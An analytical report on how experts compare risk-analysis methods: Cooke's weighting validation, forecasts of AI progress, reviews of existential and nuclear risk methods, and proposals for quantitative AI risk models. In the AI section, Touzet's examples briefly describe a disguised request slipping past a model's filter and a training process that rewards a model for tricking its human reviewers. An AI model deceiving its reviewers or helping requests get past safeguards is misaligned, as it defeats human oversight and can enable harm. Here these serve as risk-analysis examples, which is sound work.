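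*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Cooke's weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 32 of them. However, this test used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours weights that happen to fit those questions.

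Robert Clemen raised that objection in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on that question. Cooke's weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they extended the test to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against any weights based on performance. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of heads and another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five of each. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is removed to test the panel, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. This shows that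 the bias exists, but the two experts err in exactly opposite directions, so the example can't show how large the bias is on real panels. Colson and Cooke also found large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

In their own test, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and judged them on the rest, for every possible split. Cooke's weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and Cooke's weights won in 42. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about one in 5 million. This calculation assumes the studies are independent, although six came from a single project on children's health insurance.

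When Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights, it was because they gave narrower intervals. On questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke's weights made up for this with a higher information score, which was about twice as high in the 33 earlier studies. Cooke and colleagues equate a doubling roughly with halving the width of the 90% interval. Someone who wants a usable range for next year's gas leaks may well accept worse calibration in return for narrower intervals, but a regulator who mainly fears missing a catastrophe in the upper tail might not.

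For single best estimates, weighting the experts matters less than asking how uncertain they are. Averaging the experts' medians, which is roughly what most people do with best guesses, typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights therefore reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.13 compared with equal weights.

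Another objection is that experts' scores might reflect tiredness or a lucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If the differences between real experts were luck, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are evidently better calibrated than others, at least across one set of questions in their own field. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where scoring would add little.

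O'Hagan accepts that these analyses come closest to testing a whole protocol, but points out that they use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. The answers to the real questions rarely become known, so the argument for the weights depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real ones. Cooke devised the model and co-wrote both validation papers, though the data are public and another team wrote the first version of the code for the later tests.

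### Scored forecasts on AI

Colson and Cooke take the success of superforecasters, whom researchers selected from thousands of volunteers for their accuracy on questions about current events, as further support for performance weights. Superforecasters have found AI harder to predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists predicted results on three AI benchmarks and when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given the four actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

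The specialists did better, but both groups underestimated the pace of progress. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating it. Four questions aren't many, and these are closely related, since anyone who expected slow progress would have missed them all. The results are still a reason for caution about applying a score from one subject to another, because the superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on politics and current events and did worse than the specialists on AI.

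### From quantities to methods

Using scores for estimates of quantities to weight opinions about methods is harder to justify, because the two kinds of judgement draw on different knowledge. If the consultant has watched twenty teams draw event trees and the outage analyst has never used one, a regulator who weighted their opinions of event trees by these scores would almost ignore the person with the relevant experience. People who know the limits of their knowledge about breakers may also know those of their knowledge about methods, but somebody would have to test that.

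The choice among the three protocols is itself a matter of expert judgement. O'Hagan helped to develop SHELF and Cooke devised the Classical Model. Both know a great deal about calibration, yet they disagree about whether experts should talk to one another and which percentiles to ask for. The European Food Safety Authority recommends both protocols, along with a form of Delphi. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which is the most accurate, because a test would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to the protocols, and many questions whose answers later became known. Until then, he writes, the protocols represent the judgements of their developers. Scoring Cooke on seed questions about another subject, such as volcanoes, would not show which protocol is the most accurate.

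### Seed questions about methods

To answer a seed question about a method, an expert would estimate the result of a comparison they haven't seen. Suppose six teams have drawn event trees for the same substation and the organisers haven't published the results. Experts could give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the ratio between the teams' highest and lowest blackout probabilities, which would test what they know about the method's reliability. If four teams have used STPA and four have used fault trees on another case, experts could estimate how many hazards from a prepared list each group found.

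The validation papers contain a question of this kind. Before Cooke and colleagues analysed the 16 studies they added to the original 33, somebody could have asked specialists in elicitation in how many of the 16 Cooke's weights would win. Projecting the earlier rate of 26 in 33 would have given about 13. The later total of 42 wins implies that the answer was 16, if the earlier results stayed the same.

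Nobody appears to have scored experts on risk analysis methods in this way. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues list cover topics from volcanoes to sheep scab, but none is about choosing a method. The main obstacle is finding enough questions with known answers. One operator's files can supply ten seed questions about power grids, but ten about methods may need ten benchmark exercises. Asking ten questions about the same exercise is a poor substitute because the calibration score assumes independent questions, and one unusually careless team could affect all ten answers.

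Simple comparisons would need even more exercises. Suppose a specialist can pick the better of two methods 70% of the time, which would be a valuable skill. She has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, compared with 5% for somebody who tosses a coin. Ten comparisons would usually fail to identify her. Asking for probabilities helps only if the scoring suits the purpose. One common rule uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome as a penalty, so a forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Colson and Cooke object to adding up such scores, because an expert who always says 0.5 gets the same total whatever happens. They prefer to compare the stated probabilities with how often the events occurred, which again takes many questions.

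Some parts of a suitability claim are much easier to test than others. Experts can predict how many hours an event tree will take, and any organisation that commissions one can record the actual number. Questions about the spread between teams are harder to test, and questions about accuracy will be scarcest for catastrophes, where a benchmark exercise has no known answer to check against. People who choose methods also seldom get the prompt feedback that usually builds skill, so low scores on early questions wouldn't be surprising. A regulator could begin by putting questions about hours and spread to the panel members who rate the methods. If those who praise event trees most also underestimate how long they take, the regulator will have some reason to doubt their ratings before relying on them.

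## What have expert reviews concluded about methods for catastrophic risks?

Some specialists compare methods by choosing criteria, reading published studies, and arguing for a verdict on each method. They don't convene a panel or score anyone. Reviews of this kind cover nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The reviewers ran no experiments, so their verdicts depend on the criteria they chose and the studies they read.

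### Seven ways to estimate the chance of extinction

In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013), Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel argued that none of the published estimates of the chance of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. They assessed seven methods:

- simple elicitation, in which an assessor considers everything she knows and states a probability
- a "whole evidence" Bayesian method, in which she splits the danger into mutually exclusive threats and estimates how likely each is to occur and to cause extinction
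- evidential reasoning, in which she states how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction
- Bayesian networks
- influence modelling, in which she draws a simple causal model of extinction and searches existing knowledge for anything that affects its parts
- elicitation anchored in scenarios, in which she imagines ways that extinction could happen and judges what share of possible futures they represent
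- possible-worlds modelling, which takes a lot of computing

Evidential reasoning differs from ordinary probability because the assessor can leave part of her belief uncommitted. In an example from Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change gives 30% support to the claim that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and 10% to the claim that it won't. The other 60% supports neither. Suppose a second piece of evidence, about weapons, gives 20% support to survival and 40% to extinction. One common way to combine them, Dempster's rule, multiplies the shares, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

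$$\text{survival} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.35,$$

$$\text{extinction} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.37.$$

The 0.14 is the contradictory part, $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.2$. About 0.28 remains uncommitted, so the chance of extinction lies between 0.37 and 0.65. A reader who distrusts the evidence about weapons can remove it and recalculate. The rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is hard to defend when they all come from the same human history.

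Tonn and Stiefel used nine criteria. Two concern the effort a method demands from assessors and organisers. Two more are whether it can represent extinction and whether it can incorporate scientific estimates of contributing events. Four concern the audience: transparency, acceptability to academics, credibility and usefulness to policymakers, and how hard the method is to explain to non-experts. Only the last criterion, accuracy in other contexts, relies directly on a track record.

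They concluded that researchers should combine the methods. As Beard and colleagues describe the proposal, a panel of experts would study the results of every method and then give its own overall estimates. One advantage is that the panel would have something specific to investigate if, for example, a Bayesian network and a set of scenarios disagreed. But the final estimates would again come from simple elicitation. Beard and colleagues object that the extra step would blend quite different perspectives into one, lose some of their insight and introduce bias. They also think the added work might discourage researchers from doing empirical studies at all.

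### A survey of published estimates

Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods researchers had used, collecting 67 quantified claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to pandemics. Of the sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on the threat from AI.

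They then rated ten families of method on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Handling of uncertainty includes whether it can provide a margin of error and counter bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication. Unlike Tonn and Stiefel, they did not make a method's accuracy elsewhere a separate criterion, although they mention track records in the discussion.

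| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
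| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The philosophical arguments are mostly versions of the doomsday argument, which uses our position in human history to estimate how much of it remains. Authors have used different versions to support a 20% chance of extinction within a century and a chance below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues still think such arguments can help set a starting probability, which matters more than usual when there is little evidence to revise it.

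Toy models extrapolate from past events or multiply a few probabilities together. They are easy to follow, but Beard and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them objective. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a simple model to estimate the risk of laboratory research on influenza starting a pandemic. Fouchier used the same model to estimate the same risk and got a figure that differed from theirs by more than seven orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence that the method is unreliable, at least for disputed risks, because the model's structure did so little to constrain the answer.

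Fault trees and Bayesian networks handle complex systems better and show how changing one component would affect the whole. But when evidence is sparse, a Bayesian network's results depend heavily on the modeller's initial probabilities. Adapting an existing climate or pandemic model scores highest on three criteria and lowest on accessibility, because only people who understand the model thoroughly can alter it safely. The builders of these models rarely had catastrophes in mind, so an extreme result may reflect a real risk or a failure of the model.

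A less obvious flaw of opinion surveys is that the result can depend on how the organiser splits the question. Suppose three experts assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to superintelligent AI arriving, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to extinction if it does. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25. Multiplying each expert's own probabilities first gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, and the median of these is 0.09, so the first method nearly triples the answer.

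Weighting experts by their scores is difficult because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and prediction markets cannot pay out after one. Beard and colleagues favour structured elicitation, partly because a skilled interviewer can get useful answers from reluctant experts. In unpublished work, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. They disputed that it could ever happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't and had them think through what properties such a disease would need, after which they reached a reasonable degree of consensus. Only one still called it impossible, because he or she thought public health measures would always stop it. It is unclear from the consensus alone whether Manheim's challenge corrected a blind spot or pushed the specialists towards the answer he expected.

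Beard and colleagues conclude that no method is uniquely best and that researchers should choose according to their resources and how they will use the results. But if the scores in the review's table are taken literally, no weighting of the criteria could put opinion surveys or prediction markets ahead of fault trees, which score at least as well on every criterion. Bayesian networks likewise score at least as well as structured elicitation on every criterion, yet structured elicitation is the method the reviewers most want researchers to use more. Some of their reasons, such as Delphi's long history in science and policy, are hard to see in the scores. They also marked several ratings as uncertain, and changing one by a single step can reverse a comparison. When data are scarce, someone has to supply a Bayesian network's probabilities, so an analyst may need both the network and structured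 elicitation.

Beard and colleagues criticized how researchers use the methods more than the methods themselves. They found that researchers often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist, and omit their reasoning or uncertainty to protect their reputations. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a better model because it uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for confidence in the finding.

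### Does better analysis have to be harder?

Seth Baum, who has modelled the risk of nuclear war, replied that methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tend to be rated poorly on accessibility. The table supports this. If the four steps of the scale are scored from 0 to 3, with half points for mixed ratings, the correlation between accessibility and the sum of the other three scores is about −0.86. The equal spacing between steps is arbitrary, but the pattern is clear without it.

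In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his reply, Baum also argues that quantifying a risk may matter only when it affects decisions. He reasons that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and that people often make important decisions without such figures. Beard and colleagues had argued in their review that quantification is needed to set priorities and to weigh one risk against another when a technology can both help and harm. The two positions are largely compatible, because few safeguards have no downside.

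Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility in their answer, but said that their field could easily improve on both. The abstract of that answer appears in a forum discussion of *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Their review supports this claim, because a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of those who published subjective estimates reported having done it. Researchers face the trade-off only if they already use their chosen method well. Beard and colleagues also raised concerns about the definition of "existential catastrophe", which can carry a value judgement as well as a description, and stressed the context in which people quantify such risks.

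Rowe and Beard had also discussed context in an earlier paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), which distinguishes three uses of a probability. Predicting a catastrophe for insurance or a cost-benefit analysis requires an accurate figure. Setting priorities may need only the order of the risks. A rough bound that everyone accepts can be enough to coordinate different groups. They warn that people easily misapply a number produced for one use to another. For example, an estimate that a researcher offered to draw attention to a problem may later be used in a budget.

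### Methods for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

The US defence authorisation act for 2020 directed the Department of Defense to commission the largest of these reviews from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists the committee's five tasks. The committee had to identify the risks, explore the literature, assess what quantitative and non-quantitative methods can contribute, examine the assumptions behind US security strategy, and describe how methods and assumptions affect that strategy, but it was not asked to estimate the risks.

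In the first phase, the committee used unclassified literature and briefings from outside experts and officials. In the second, it held classified meetings over seven months with agencies, military commands and retired officials, and asked who was using which methods. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) is the fuller public account of the second phase. Like the UK's national review, it is good evidence of what officials do and want. The committee says it did not evaluate the quality of the analyses, so the testimony can't show that any of the methods gives accurate results.

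The National Academies committee described each method's strengths, limitations and uses, but did not score the methods. Qualitative work can lay out how a system functions or what options each side has in a crisis. Qualitative game theory, for example, contributed to the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Quantitative work attaches probabilities to that structure. Probabilistic risk assessment, which often combines fault trees and event trees, can trace a terrorist plot from acquiring material to detonation, but it quickly becomes difficult when scenarios are complicated. Agent-based models simulate individuals who follow set rules, but the committee notes that almost no data exist for calibrating such a model to nuclear risks. It also wants every model validated before use, which leaves analysts very little they may use to assess the overall risk of nuclear war.

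The committee proposed asking smaller questions, such as whether a sensor at a border crossing will detect a given level of radiation, or how fast a material inside a weapon degrades. Analysts can test the answers, and officials can act on them. The committee doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would be relevant to policy, given its uncertainty.

The committee did think one rough approach to estimating the overall risk was worth investigating. Martin Hellman, who briefed the committee, starts with two probabilities of nuclear war, one that he considers clearly too high (1% a day, which would make the chance of getting through a year only $0.99^{365} \approx 0.03$) and one that he considers clearly too low (one in a million a year). He moves both bounds inwards by factors of ten until he reaches values he can't easily rule out. He estimates the risk at about 1% a year, to an order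 of magnitude. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 helps with the upper bound, because at 10% a year the chance of 77 years without one is about 0.0003. That chance is 0.46 at 1% a year and 0.93 at 0.1%, so the record gives little help in choosing between those two, and Hellman's choice rests on judgement. The committee says the approach has not been widely tested.

A National Academies committee concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker, and easier to communicate, than absolute ones. It added that an analyst generally has to start from an absolute risk to calculate a relative one. This claim is too strong for some cases, such as the two power grid safeguards, whose ratio stayed correct even when the overall estimate was wrong.

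Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism call for different methods because the adversaries differ. War involves a few states whose leaders, goals and forces analysts can study in detail. Adversarial risk analysis, which puts probabilities on an opponent's goals and beliefs, may therefore suit a threat from North Korea but would be hard to use on opportunistic terrorists. Terrorists' main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material, so analysts look at where the material is, how well it is guarded, and the possible routes from theft to attack.

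US agencies use both probabilistic and qualitative methods. The Department of Homeland Security runs a probabilistic assessment of terrorism that covers many combinations of group, target and weapon. US Strategic Command, which oversees nuclear forces, makes a qualitative assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail for each nuclear-armed adversary and updates it daily. It relies on "adversary decision calculus", a reading of the opponent's goals, psychology and reasoning. The committee thinks this approach is weak at analyzing how each side responds to the other, and that working through scenarios would force analysts to pay more attention to those responses.

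Both assessments also have gaps in coverage because the work is divided between agencies. Strategic Command's assessment leaves out accidental launch, although the committee's list of routes to nuclear war includes accidents. The Homeland Security model excludes insiders at nuclear facilities because they are other agencies' responsibility, yet insiders carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable material about which enough is known to tell. Better probabilities alone would not close these gaps. The committee also found that other agencies either did not know about the assessments or dismissed them.

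### The verdicts by purpose

| Purpose | Beard and colleagues | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unforeseen hazards | Delphi, which researchers have used to identify emerging risks in biotechnology | Scenarios, and network models that trace an adversary's possible paths |
| Ranking risks | Delphi or IDEA, in place of less transparent expert workshops | Relative risks of classes of scenario, such as sabotage against a radiological device |
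| Comparing safeguards | Fault trees and Bayesian networks | Probabilistic risk assessment; for force structures, models of what would survive a first strike |
| Testing a limit | Adapted large-scale models, where one exists | Tests and models of single components; overall estimates are too uncertain |

Neither review discusses limits directly, so the last row is an inference from each review's comments on accuracy. Tonn and Stiefel have no column because they considered only one task, estimating the probability of extinction.

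The most useful agreement in the table is on how to compare safeguards. Both reviews recommend methods that break a system into parts, because an analyst can then change one part and see what happens to the rest. All the reviewers also agree that no single method is enough. That is easy to agree on, because it would be false only if one method were best at everything, and an analyst can't use it to choose a method.

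Experts disagree about whether to estimate an overall risk at all. The National Academies committee doubted the relevance of such estimates, whereas Hellman thinks that even a range covering two orders of magnitude can inform policy. Rowe and Beard cite an even wider range from Barrett and colleagues, who put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard see the high upper end as a reason to pay attention, though policymakers might dismiss so wide a range as ignorance. Their reasoning seems right for deciding whether to study the risk further. It would work badly as a general rule for setting budgets, because the risks that analysts understand least would tend to have the highest upper ends and get the most money.

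Some of the agreement comes from shared sources. Beard and colleagues endorse most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations, take much of their account of subjective methods from that review, and cite it when they call Bayesian networks promising for existential risk. The two reviews' support for those networks is therefore not fully independent. Both reviews also come from a small field, and critics say the moral assumptions of its founders shape its analyses.

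The nuclear review is more separate, but not entirely. Beard and colleagues single out Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as good practice, and the National Academies committee uses a fault tree by Barrett and colleagues as an example. Hellman is more closely connected to the committee's study. A committee member writes, in a publication of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), that a proposal by Hellman ultimately led to the study. The committee's table of methods also refers readers to a volume that James Scouras edited for APL, in which Hellman wrote the chapter on probabilistic risk assessment. Beard and colleagues, who had no such connection to the study, accuse Hellman of openly picking evidence to avoid appearing alarmist.

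## What have experts said about methods for AI risk?

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model the systemic risks of their most advanced systems with "state of the art" methods. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Code doesn't define these methods, and there is no consensus on what they are. California's SB 53 law and the safety commitments that 16 developers signed in Seoul in 2024 also leave the details largely open.

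Experts agree far more on whether developers should assess risks than on how. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and 94% that they should do so before training one. A 2026 Delphi study asked 272 experts about AI risks, and 214 of them (79%) completed every round. A panel like this can help a regulator decide which risks to examine first. But even if all 214 ranked cyberattacks above disinformation, the regulator wouldn't know whether to examine cyberattacks with an event tree or a Bayesian network, and the panellists may never have used either.

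### Ten techniques from older industries

Koessler and Schuett wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started from the IEC standard, then searched textbooks and guidelines from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques, but most of the popular ones were already in the IEC standard.

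Koessler and Schuett then excluded techniques that apply only to business risks, neglect rare disasters, aim to make people reliable at routine tasks, or came from the study of hardware failures. Of the rest, they prioritized techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine different people's views or clarify future developments, and they preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones. Some of these choices depend on how AI companies worked in 2023. For example, they assumed that no employee had a routine task that could cause a catastrophe if done badly, and they advised companies to reconsider if employees came to oversee dangerous AI systems.

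Ten techniques remained, and each received one of three grades.

| Step | Strongly recommended | Recommended | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Typologies and taxonomies of risks | Scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams | |
| Analysing risks | Delphi | Causal mapping, bow tie analysis | Cross-impact analysis, STPA |
| Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Risk matrices | | Checklists |

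A fishbone diagram sorts the causes of an event into categories such as people and equipment. In causal mapping, a group draws arrows between causes and effects. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how much each event would change the probability of the others.

The grades are best read as the overall judgement of two informed people, Koessler and Schuett, who give enough of their reasons for a company to disagree. They explain how they selected the techniques, but they give no rule for the grades, and no panel voted on them. Neither effort nor evidence of accuracy explains the grades. STPA and cross-impact analysis take a lot of time and received the lowest grade, but Delphi and taxonomies can also take a lot of time and received the highest. Delphi has some evidence of accuracy. In a study spanning 30 years, a panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in mental health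 care would happen. Tossing a coin would do that well only about 1.5% of the time, although predicting that everything would happen might also have done well if most of it did. Risk matrices received the same grade because they are easy to use and make comparisons clear, even though Koessler and Schuett warn that the resulting rankings can mislead people.

Koessler and Schuett did not list fault trees or event trees as separate techniques. They thought these might be too simple for catastrophic AI risks because they reduce causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. They found only one earlier academic review of several techniques, in which Barrett and Baum (2017) had suggested fault trees and event trees.

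### Old techniques with new examples

Two years later, Touzet and colleagues again included fault trees and event trees, in a comparison of seven techniques for building scenarios. They describe what is distinctive about each technique and give an AI example. Their fault tree works backwards from a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Their example for STPA is the release of a language model, in which an automated filter lets through a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human who could override it is delayed. For failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail, the example is a training process that rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers.

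They also compare ways to quantify the scenarios. They consider Bayesian networks excellent when several factors interact, but warn that the graph is a strong assumption and hard to validate fully. Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a result is by calculating it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, but poor inputs still produce poor results.

Touzet and colleagues do not rank the techniques. Their examples also differ between techniques, so readers can't compare the results of two techniques on the same case.

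They do recommend combining structured scenarios, such as trees, with methods that allow for dependence between the steps. Ignoring dependence can cause a large error. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. If one AI capability determines success at all four, so that an attacker who can do one step can do them all, the probability is 0.5, eight times as high. The example doesn't show whether experts can estimate the dependence well enough to reduce that error.

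### Two proposals for AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Their paper draws on the discussion and compares two proposals for modelling AI risks with numbers.

One is scenario-based estimation, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed mainly on cyberattacks. The modellers choose combinations of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a small set that is plausible and representative. For each one, they estimate

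$$\text{expected annual damage} = N \times a \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ after completing the earlier ones, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. They do this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI and then for attackers who have an AI model.

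Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, the three steps of an attack have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the yearly attempts per group to 6 and the first two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the expected damage rises to about $65 million. The additional groups multiply the damage by 1.2, the additional attempts by 1.5 and the higher probabilities by 1.8. In a real model, Murray and colleagues use distributions instead of single numbers.

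Jackson and five colleagues published the other proposal earlier in 2026. They use a Bayesian network to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The network represents the variables that jointly determine the threat, including the defences, rather than following one attack step by step. A standard network can't contain feedback loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. It can also require many estimates. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

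The proposals are more similar than their names suggest. Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, which contains fragments of fault trees and event trees. The main difference is that one proposal models particular attacks, while the other models the wider system of capabilities and defences. A developer choosing between them should therefore start with the decision it has to make rather than the type of diagram.

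### One model or several?

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field will need several models, but no consensus on which model structure suits which class of AI risk. The candidates include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, which add decisions to a network of uncertain variables.

The first argument is that different questions may need different models. A regulator judging whether a system has crossed a limit needs a model that gives clear results near that limit, while a regulator comparing safeguards needs one that accurately represents the causes they act on. Jackson and colleagues add that limits set in advance will probably require simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory work does. This is a sound argument against using one model for everything, but it doesn't show whether a tree or a network is better for either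 question.

The second reason is to compare several models of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that if models with different assumptions agree, analysts can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They also suggest that agreement on the order of the safeguards may be more important than the accuracy of the estimates themselves. For example, one model might put the damage from AI-written phishing at $900 million a year and another at $60 million, but both could still rank the safeguards in the same order.

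| Safeguard | Damage prevented, first model | Damage prevented, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | $180 million | $6 million |
| Mail filters | $450 million | $24 million |
| Separate control network | $720 million | $45 million |

The models rank the safeguards in the same order, although their totals differ by a factor of 15. If the safeguards cost about the same, the ranking is enough to choose one, but it doesn't show whether that one is worth buying. For example, if the separate network costs $100 million a year, it is a bargain according to the first model and a waste of money according to the second.

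Jackson and colleagues also favour averaging the results, and cite weather forecasting, where weighted averages of several models give well-calibrated probabilities. Forecasters can keep revising the weights because they soon learn whether it rained, but AI risk modellers seldom have such observations. With equal weights, the two models above would average $480 million, a figure that neither supports. Showing both results is more honest, at least until there are data to weight them with. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence if they use the same experts or the same tests of AI capabilities, because an error in those inputs would affect both.

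### Doubts about detail and coverage

Some workshop participants doubted that greater complexity is justified when data are so poor. A detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy while its results depend heavily on untested assumptions. The number of possible dependencies between pairs of inputs also grows quickly, from 10 with 5 inputs to 45 with 10 inputs. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

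Murray and colleagues see advantages in dividing a risk model into narrow steps. A narrow step is easier to estimate than a broad one, matches a single test of AI capabilities more closely, and shows where a safeguard would help most. But they acknowledge that a modeller who divides a step must list the ways of completing it. An expert who estimates the whole step may allow for a way that the modeller would have missed.

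Small errors can also compound. If experts underestimate the probability of each of ten steps by 20%, the combined probability is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ times the correct figure. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but experts who all underestimate attackers' skill will err in the same direction at every step. Splitting a risk into smaller steps therefore helps only if it improves experts' judgment of each step enough to outweigh this compounding.

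The workshop also raised the problem of coverage. A model of a few scenarios leaves out the damage from all the others, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. If the model's estimates are sound, a lower bound can show that the risk exceeds a limit, but not that it stays below that limit. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to show that a system is safe to release.

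Murray and colleagues try to address the problem by estimating how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider category they represent and adjusting the limit to match. For example, if the scenarios account for a fifth of all damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, a limit of $1 billion becomes $200 million. But that share would be a judgement, and any error in it would change the adjusted limit proportionally. Murray and colleagues also say that their method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling such losses separately. The separate model is most needed when the method is applied to catastrophes.

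### How strong is the workshop's evidence?

It is hard to tell how many of the workshop's participants supported any given view. Jackson and colleagues give the number of participants and their fields, but no names, selection criteria or date. They don't explain how they recorded or analysed the discussion. They report no votes, so the "emerging consensus" on using several models could mean that 12 of the 22 participants agreed, or all of them.

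Jackson and colleagues combine the discussion with literature reviews and their own later analysis. They attribute some views to participants, including the doubts about complexity, but make other arguments, including the one for averaging several models, without attributing them to anyone. The doubts about complexity are therefore evidence of what at least some specialists think, while the case for averaging has to be judged on its reasoning.

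Six of the paper's eleven authors had helped develop the approaches it compares. Jackson, Raman and Madkour co-wrote the proposal for a Bayesian network. Murray and Papadatos co-wrote the scenario-based method, and Kryś co-wrote its application to cyberattacks. A seventh, Wisakanto, led the development of another method, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI and which the paper calls "robust and defensible". In a SSHAC earthquake study, they would count as proponents of their own models.

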